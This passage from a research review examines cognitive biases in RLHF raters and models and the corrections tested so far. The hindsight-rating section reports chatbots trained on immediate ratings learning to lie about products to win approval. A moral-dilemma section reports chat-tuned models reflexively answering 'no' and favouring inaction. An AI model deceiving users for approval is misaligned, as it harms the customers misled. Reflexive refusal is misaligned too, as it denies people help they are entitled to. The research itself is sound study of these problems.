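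A second measure, based on how familiar the stories were to each family's final model, did keep changing during preference training. Other work points the opposite way. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an analysis in which imitation preserved the variety of answers and preference training reduced it. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), imitation can make a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. Typicality bias in ratings seems real, but how much it contributes to repetitive model output is unsettled.

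Nik Khah and Bahreini also used each stage as a judge of stories from the other family. If preference training had passed on a taste for the familiar, trained judges should have favoured predictable stories more than untrained judges did. When asked which story was better, no judge showed an increase in this preference of as much as one percentage point, although the data can't rule out an increase of about five points on the most unequal pairs. The length of a story and the order in which the judge saw the two stories did become more influential.

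These judges were language models, not reward models, so the result doesn't directly contradict Zhang and colleagues. Together with Wu's correlation of 0.16, it adds to the evidence that length affects trained scorers. Length is a natural candidate for a pooled error because every answer has a length. But a longer answer often contains more of what the user asked for, and neither study compared answers that differed only in padding.

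### Models before and after instruction tuning

Several researchers have looked for classic human biases in finished models and tried to work out which training stage put them there. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared models before and after developers tuned them to follow instructions. They tested three biases, each with a neutral version of a question and a version that tempts people into the bias:

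- **Certainty effect.** In the neutral version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the other, it chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. This is the common ratio effect from the laboratory experiments.
- **Belief bias.** The model judges whether an argument is logically valid. The neutral version uses made-up words, and the other uses real things, so that the conclusion is believable or unbelievable.
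- **Decoy effect.** The model chooses between two products. In the second version there is also a third product that is clearly worse than one of them, which makes people like that one more.

The bias score is how often the model picks the tempting option in the second version, minus how often it picks that option in the neutral version. If the rates are 90% and 70%, the score is 0.20. For belief bias, the score compares rates of correct judgements, since belief and logic support the same answer in the tempting version.

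| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments | Decoy effect, dearer product | Decoy effect, cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned, with RLHF) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
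| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct (tuned) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The certainty effect and belief bias rose after tuning in all three families, while the decoy effect was erratic. Only the step from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 provides evidence about raters' comparisons, because Itzhak and colleagues treat the later model as the one with RLHF. The certainty effect nearly tripled at that step, but this is only one pair of commercial models, which may have differed in other ways.

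A score near zero for an untuned model is also ambiguous, because a model that doesn't understand the question will answer both versions in much the same way and look unbiased. Nik Khah and Bahreini note that their judges would show the same pattern whether training made them biased or only made them competent. They therefore first checked that each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. Untuned GPT-3 scored zero without a comparable check.

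In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested where the biases come from. They chose two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, whose biases had moved in opposite directions after tuning. The certainty effect, for example, was −0.13 in OLMo and 0.17 in T5 after tuning. They then tuned each model separately on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases. Models tuned on the same data should resemble each other if the biases came from that data, whereas models with the same pretraining should resemble each other if the biases came from pretraining.

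The models' biases depended more on the original model than on the instruction data. Most models built on OLMo kept a negative certainty effect and most built on T5 kept a positive one, whichever instruction data they were tuned on. Across all 32 biases, the models also grouped better by original model than by instruction data, as did versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers. But the groups were loose. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means tighter groups, grouping by original model scored 0.10, by instruction data 0.03, and at random 0.01. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so "pretraining" here covers everything about the original model.

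The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The 2023 study compared the strength of a few biases before and after tuning, while the 2025 study examined which tuned models have similar patterns of bias. Both results would hold if tuning brings out biases that pretraining left latent, which is the interpretation Itzhak and colleagues favour.

A larger limitation of the 2025 study is that it did not test whether raters' choices implant these biases. Its models learned from example answers, with no comparisons and no reward model, so its results weaken the idea that example answers implant them. Pretraining may still pass on human errors through imitation, since a model that learns to predict what people write will also learn to predict their mistakes. This need not involve any judgement about what people want.

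### Inaction in moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a bias that seems to arise when developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. They compared people's answers to moral dilemmas with those of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the first study, as described in an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, 285 Americans and the models answered 22 dilemmas. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did, a stronger form of what psychologists call omission bias. A second study with 490 people found the same.

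Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

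To find the source, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the pretrained version, the chat version, and Centaur, which researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, only the chat version showed strong omission and "no" biases. Because all three versions share the same original model, this is better evidence about tuning than a comparison between companies, but it covers only one model family.

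If raters had passed on their own omission bias, one would expect Centaur, which learned directly from human choices, to show it too. People also didn't have the models' habit of answering "no", so the models can't have copied it from them. Besides using raters' preferences, companies train chat models to be careful, and a habit of declining doubtful requests could affect advice about roommates. Raters may have contributed by rewarding cautious answers, but the comparison can't separate their influence from the companies'.

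The results of tests like these also depend on small details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' moral judgements, and concluded that some earlier findings do not hold up. A test that uses only one wording can therefore make a model look biased when it just tends to pick one label.

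### Loss aversion, waiting and defaults in recent models

Evidence on the classic economic biases is more mixed. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked four families of models well-known questions from psychology. One pair of questions describes the same final amounts first as gains and then as losses.

On questions about preferences like these, newer and larger models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the human answer to one of six questions, while the small Claude 3 Haiku gave it to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, larger models made fewer of the errors that people make. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, compared with two for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

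Bini and colleagues conjecture that preference training explains the first trend, since it aligns models with human preferences. We would expect this pattern if training treated biases about risk as values and factual errors as errors. But they didn't compare models with and without preference training, and six questions are a small sample. Larger models may also recognise famous questions and recall how people answer them. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

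Marks and Vollberg (2026) got different results with newer models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, they had nine tuned models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose between sure amounts and coin flips for up to £12. They estimated that the models weighted losses 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as equal gains, compared with the average of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found for people. Five of the nine models took the coin flip at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. Most models were cautious only when the two options were worth the same on average, in which case they preferred the sure amount.

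When asked how an outcome would feel, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. A pretrained model without tuning did the same, although Marks and Vollberg call that result preliminary. In the two models they tested further, the difference mostly disappeared or reversed when the model rated all the amounts together, so the format of the question affected the answer, as it does with people. These results don't look like loss aversion that the models learned from human raters.

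Tests of waiting and defaults in recent models are harder to find. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models with 30,000 questions on 30 biases, including status quo bias and loss aversion. Itzhak and colleagues used these questions in their tuning experiment, which traced the overall pattern of biases to pretraining. That result does not show whether preference training strengthens status quo bias in particular.

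All these tests are limited because they ask a model to choose as if it were a participant. Marks and Vollberg did this deliberately, to measure the model's own answers and not its predictions about users. But a model could turn down every gamble itself and still understand that a particular user would regret missing one. None of these experiments provided both kinds of evidence needed to show that a model has learned a bias as a value. Researchers would have to show that the model applies the bias when it helps a user, for instance by advising a customer to keep a worse bank account, and that its advice changes when the raters' comparisons change.

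There is therefore much better evidence that models learn raters' habits in judging text, especially a lean towards agreement, than that they learn economic biases as values. We would expect this difference from the way raters work. In the Nairobi experiment, present bias nearly vanished when the money was a few hours away, and a rater who compares two answers about somebody else's pension gets none of the money. Neither answer is the default, so status quo bias can affect the choice only if the answers themselves recommend leaving things alone. Loss aversion could affect ratings more easily, if raters prefer advice that dwells on what might go wrong. Raters do face an immediate temptation to skip checking the answers, and giving in to it would favour answers that sound confident, familiar and agreeable.

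## Tests of corrections to preference-based training

Raters who don't check the answers tend to share a bias toward the confident one. Developers can try to prevent this bias while collecting the raters' choices, correct for it when fitting a reward model to those choices, or have an AI system do the rating instead. Researchers have tested several such corrections, mostly on a small scale or with simulated raters.

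### Borrowing from survey research

RLHF is partly a survey, because developers select people, ask them questions and combine the answers. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, find that current practice falls short of survey researchers' standards. Their concerns include whether the questions measure what developers want to know, which population the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers. The paper is a critique and does not test a remedy.

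Survey researchers have remedies, such as showing options in random order. Suppose raters lean by 0.4 units towards whichever answer comes first. If a developer always puts the newer model's answer first, it will win 60% of comparisons between equally good answers, however many raters there are. In random order, each answer has the advantage half the time, so the reward model cannot learn the lean as a preference. Random ordering removes an error that all raters share, and the only assumption it requires is that the order of the answers should not matter. Confident wording is harder to correct for because it is part of the answer. A developer could have raters compare confident and hedged versions of the same content, but would still have to decide how much confidence is worth.

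Another remedy is to ask the same person to rate the same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated and reworded items in two public collections of ratings. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In one collection, which covered harmful requests, raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

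This large change may not be an improvement. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the 13 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters this way produces better reward models. This filtering is based on the assumption that consistent raters are better guides than inconsistent ones, but a rater who always falls for confident answers is perfectly consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checks based on agreement between raters do not remove a bias the raters share either.

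### Teaching raters to choose as the learner expects

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit the learner's model, rather than adjusting the model to fit people as most researchers do. Their raters compared short clips of a vehicle making deliveries on a grid. The experimenters knew the true reward because they had taught every rater how many points each event was worth. They steered some raters towards adding up the points inside each clip, and others towards judging how far each clip departed from good decisions, which was the alternative model that Knox and colleagues had proposed earlier.

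In groups of about 40 people, showing the relevant score next to each clip clearly moved choices towards the intended model. But a developer who could show that score would already know the reward, so training raters is more practical. In groups of ten, people learned to calculate one of the scores, practised with feedback and then rated 50 pairs of clips. Their choices also fitted the intended model better than those of untrained raters.

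The effect on the learned reward was less consistent. The learned reward led to near-optimal driving more often when raters were trained to judge decisions, but less often when they were trained to add up points. The researchers attribute the decrease to several reward functions fitting such choices equally well. When raters learned one of the methods in the delivery game and then rated clips from a different game, only adding up points carried over. The researchers suspect that judging decisions tired people out because the calculation is harder.

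Changing only the question had a smaller effect. One group of nine people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", and their choices shifted slightly towards adding up points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no statistically significant shift. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to steer raters towards a third model steered them towards judging decisions instead.

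Rater training and question wording affect every rater, so they could remove a mismatch that runs through a whole dataset, but a badly worded question could also introduce one. Both methods correct only how raters turn their values into choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their study leaves out risk aversion and other kinds of irrationality, and a rater who believes a false answer would still favour it after training. The method also assumes that people's values stay the same while the way they express them changes. That was easy to assume in a game where the experimenters set the points, but nobody has set points for what a rater considers a good answer.

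### Rating after the consequences are known

A rater who judges advice as soon as they receive it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this rewards a model for raising false hopes. In simplified form, they compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

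$U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the person if the facts are $s$. In the first formula, the facts come from the person's beliefs $b$, which depend on their state of mind $z$ after the conversation. In the second, they come from a model of the world, $P$, that was not given the conversation.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a suitable television at the lowest price is worth 1, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1. If the chatbot honestly says there are none, the customer gets 0. If it falsely says that a particular set has 8K, and the customer is 90% sure it does, the purchase seems worth $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.8$ right after the conversation, so the lie gets the better rating. Once the television arrives without 8K, the purchase is worth −1.

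Liang and colleagues trained chatbots on this kind of task, using another language model to play the customers and supply the ratings. In one condition the simulated customer rated the conversation immediately. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome of its purchase. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the true value to the customer fell below zero. The researchers then had 200 people shop with the finished chatbots, in ten scenarios:

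| Result with human shoppers | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once they knew whether the item was suitable (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the shopper (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

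A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. People tested the result but did not supply the training data, so it is still unknown whether human raters who see simulated outcomes would give equally useful ratings.

Hindsight works on one comparison at a time, but it can still remove an error that all raters share, because it gives each of them the fact they were missing. This depends on the simulation being accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that even with an inaccurate simulation, a chatbot gains nothing by distorting its answers if the simulation doesn't depend on them. But a simulation in which an ineffective food supplement works would still favour every answer that recommends it.

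The normative assumption is that people judge better afterwards. This is hard to dispute in the shop, where customers had stated what they needed. It is less clear for the student who could write or take the evening off. The next morning, the student sees the finished pages and no longer feels the tiredness, so a hindsight rating would tend to reflect the long-run view. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour that view, but Bernheim and Rangel did not think choices alone could justify it.

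### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the choices alone and change how much the reward model learns from each one. Developers usually give the rationality parameter $\beta$ a single value for all comparisons. In this method, a language model acting as judge estimates the probability $D_f$ that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the choice gets its own value:

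$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D_f)}}$$

$\theta$ is the estimated chance of bias at which $\beta_{\text{new}}$ falls to a half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. In the main test, $\theta$ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30, so $\beta_{\text{new}}$ was 0.95 for a choice with a 30% chance of being biased and 0.05 for one with a 50% chance.

For that test, Horter and colleagues used Malberg and colleagues' questions on 29 kinds of cognitive bias. They turned each question into a choice between a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who usually preferred the biased answer. They then trained a reward model on the raters' choices, used it to train a language model, and counted how often the language model gave the sound answer to new questions. Before this training, the language model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

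| Biased labels for each sound label | Sound answers with fixed weights | Sound answers with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With fixed weights and three biased labels for every sound one, the trained model almost never gave the sound answer. Training had amplified the bias in the labels, as it amplifies agreement in Shapira and colleagues' analysis. Adjusting the weights more than reversed this amplification and did not significantly lower performance on TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness.

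The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed weights. For the four it recognised little better than chance, the share rose by one point or less.

This suggests that the judge supplied most of what the model learned. When half the labels are biased and half are sound, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, yet the model still reached 82.7% accuracy, close to the judge's own 82.2% on a separate set of pairs. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random weights, but not with training directly on the judge's verdicts, which might have done as well. They also used known right answers to choose $\theta$ and $k$, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was consistently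 wrong. The method therefore needs some known answers, as did Shah and colleagues' first algorithm, which learned the planner from tasks with known rewards.

A further experiment on 205 questions with a stronger judge shows that a label's weight must depend on the answer the rater chose. When the weight depended only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias, the model gave the sound answer 9.4% of the time, no better than with fixed weights. All four labels on a question then lost weight equally, so the three biased ones still outweighed the sound one. Weights based on the chosen answer raised the rate to 54.6%.

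### Why a low weight does not reverse a preference

The reward model learns from each choice by reducing the loss

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_{\text{new}}\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

A low positive $\beta_{\text{new}}$ weakens the push towards the chosen answer but never reverses it. With one sound label and three biased ones, all at full weight, the best fit puts the sound answer 1.1 units behind. If the sound label has a weight of 0.95 and the biased ones 0.05 each, the best fit puts the sound answer 2.6 units ahead, because the biased labels now have little influence. If all four labels are biased, the reward model can only learn to favour the biased answer, or learn next to nothing. The method can therefore remove an error that recurs throughout a dataset, but only if some raters avoid it.

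Inferring the opposite preference requires a stronger assumption, that the learner knows what the rater would have chosen without the bias. A more careful version corrects for the size of the bias. In the earlier example, a shared bias of 0.8 units lowered the accurate answer's share of choices from 60% to 40%, or log-odds of −0.4. A learner that knows the size of the bias can add 0.8 back to get log-odds of 0.4, which corresponds to the original 60%. This works even if every rater has the bias, but its size has to be estimated from something other than the choices.

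Lowering the weight of every choice of the inaccurate answer to 0.05 makes the reward model favor the accurate answer, but too strongly. The model would put the accurate answer 3.3 units ahead, as if raters preferred it 97% of the time. This correction discards the choices of people who would have picked the other answer even without the error, perhaps because it was clearer. That does little harm when the other answer is false. It matters more for loss aversion, which was probably part taste and part error in the laboratory, because the learner would discard the taste along with the error.

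### Building loss aversion into the training formula

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do not try to remove a bias. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and it trains a language model to maximise a value function modelled on prospect theory. The data are single answers that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, with no need for pairs. For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, the value is

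$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta (r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and the reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the model's own answers. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function because that function makes training unstable. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve flattens, and two weights, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, replace the single coefficient of loss aversion.

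KTO thus assumes that a model should serve people's utility in the form prospect theory gives it. If $\lambda_U$ is larger than $\lambda_D$, training puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on producing good ones, and treats that asymmetry as a preference to satisfy. A developer who thinks loss aversion is a mistake can set the weights equal, but the method gives no guidance on whether to do so. A "loss" in KTO is an answer worse than the model's usual ones, not a financial loss, so a model trained this way won't necessarily advise people to avoid risky investments.

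In practice, the weights are often chosen for reasons unrelated to psychology. *SLIME* (2026) describes them as a way to handle unbalanced data. If users mark 90 answers as good and 10 as bad, a developer who wants both groups to count equally would make $\lambda_U$ nine times as large as $\lambda_D$. That is four times the ratio Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses and gains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends KTO for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, especially when one kind of label dominates or the labels are noisy.

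The flat ends of the curve protect against noise because answers there have little influence on training. With $\beta = 1$, a "desirable" answer that has become much less likely ($r - z_0 = -5$) has about a fortieth of the influence of one at the reference point. An answer with a stray wrong label often ends up there because the label conflicts with the rest of the data. A shared error doesn't have this effect because the other labels support it, so KTO gives no special protection against it.

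Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that, for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also found that the formulas for DPO and another standard method already include some features of prospect theory, and suggested that this partly explains the methods' success. But tests of answer quality cannot show whether loss aversion should be kept.

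Later results are mixed. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) calls KTO effective but found that its own method did better with fewer settings to tune. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions, and none outperformed the original. This is indirect evidence about KTO, but it suggests that changing the shape of the formula seldom matters much. Researchers still build on KTO, for example in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), where the feedback comes from running programs. Because that feedback doesn't come from human judgments, KTO's account of how people weigh losses is unlikely to explain its appeal there.

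The original KTO left out prospect theory's distorted probabilities, on the grounds that people never see the full range of answers a model might give. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) added such distortions to DPO, KTO and a third method. Models trained this way on existing data matched the performance of models that generated new answers throughout training, and training ran up to six times faster. Here too, the researchers tried to match a human distortion and judged the result by performance.

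### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can also do without most human ratings. In constitutional AI, they write principles that a language model uses to criticise and revise answers and to supply the feedback for a reward model. Liang and colleagues cite research in which this kind of AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge should remove errors caused by working conditions, such as fatigue, time pressure, money at stake, and the effects of stress that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect. It does not remove errors caused by missing information at the time of rating. In the shopping experiment, a language model played the customers who rewarded false promises during training. Its ratings relied on the chatbot's claims alone, so rating after the outcome helped for the same reason it would help people.

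An AI judge can also inherit errors from the human text it learned to predict and from any human comparisons used to tune it, and it has weaknesses of its own, such as changing its judgment under pressure. Using a single judge for everything also loses the benefit of averaging across human raters, which cancels much of their individual bias. Suppose raters' personal biases vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4. The average bias of 100 raters would typically be about 0.04, while a single judge with a bias of 0.4 would apply the full bias to every comparison.

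A single judge is easier to correct, though. If it favours answers that agree with the user, a developer can add a principle against this and have the judge rate the whole dataset again, which would be slow and expensive with people. This could remove an error shared by all the data, only if the developer notices the error and the judge can recognise it. Horter and colleagues' four unrecognised biases suggest that the judge may not.

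The normative assumptions are now in the principles and in how the judge interprets them. A principle of choosing the more helpful answer doesn't settle whether it is helpful to tell the heir in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's question to keep the high-risk shares. Instructing the judge to ignore which option is the default would settle this, but the judge would then also ignore any real trouble involved in switching. Outsiders can at least read and dispute written principles if the developer publishes them. But Ghafouri and colleagues extend their doubts about raters to the principles behind constitutional AI and to AI judges, because both depend on human judgements that may be no more settled than the ratings they replace.

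### The charge of paternalism

Correcting people's choices can replace what they want with what an expert thinks they should want. Horter and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, since it lets a language model overrule what people explicitly said. They reply that the model overrules people only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that they choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may help people with little time, but that a language model should not pass them on to users who may accept its answers with little question.

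The reply works well for errors of logic, such as the paper's example of believing that a woman is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which cannot be true. It works less well for biases that are not agreed to be errors. Malberg and colleagues' questions also cover loss aversion and status quo bias. Experiments have shown that these choices depend on the format or the default, but have not shown which choice is the mistake. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people where their choices conflicted with the independence rule, people left almost half of the conflicts unchanged. A method that discounts every choice matching a listed bias would overrule people who had considered the point and disagreed.

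Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues face a related worry, because they set out to influence people. They answer that they change how raters express their values and leave the values themselves alone. They also cite research in which raters overrode their own judgement because they knew that their ratings would train a system and wanted it to learn a certain norm. A detector of biased choices could mistake these deliberate ratings for errors.

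The seriousness of the objection depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgement, those who provide evidence about facts, and those who have authority over how the system should behave. If a company hires raters to apply its guidelines, correcting their mistakes is ordinary quality control. If raters provide evidence about which answer is accurate, the developer can discount unreliable raters. But if raters speak for the public on a question of values, giving some of their choices a weight of 0.05 is close to discarding votes.

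Training on uncorrected data would not be neutral, because developers already tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements, as D'Alonzo and colleagues describe. Of the corrections tested so far, hindsight ratings come closest to leaving the decision with the person, who rates again after learning what happened. Shoppers in the hindsight test could change their minds once they knew whether the television had 8K. The simulated raters in Horter and colleagues' experiment had no opportunity to say whether they stood by their choices.
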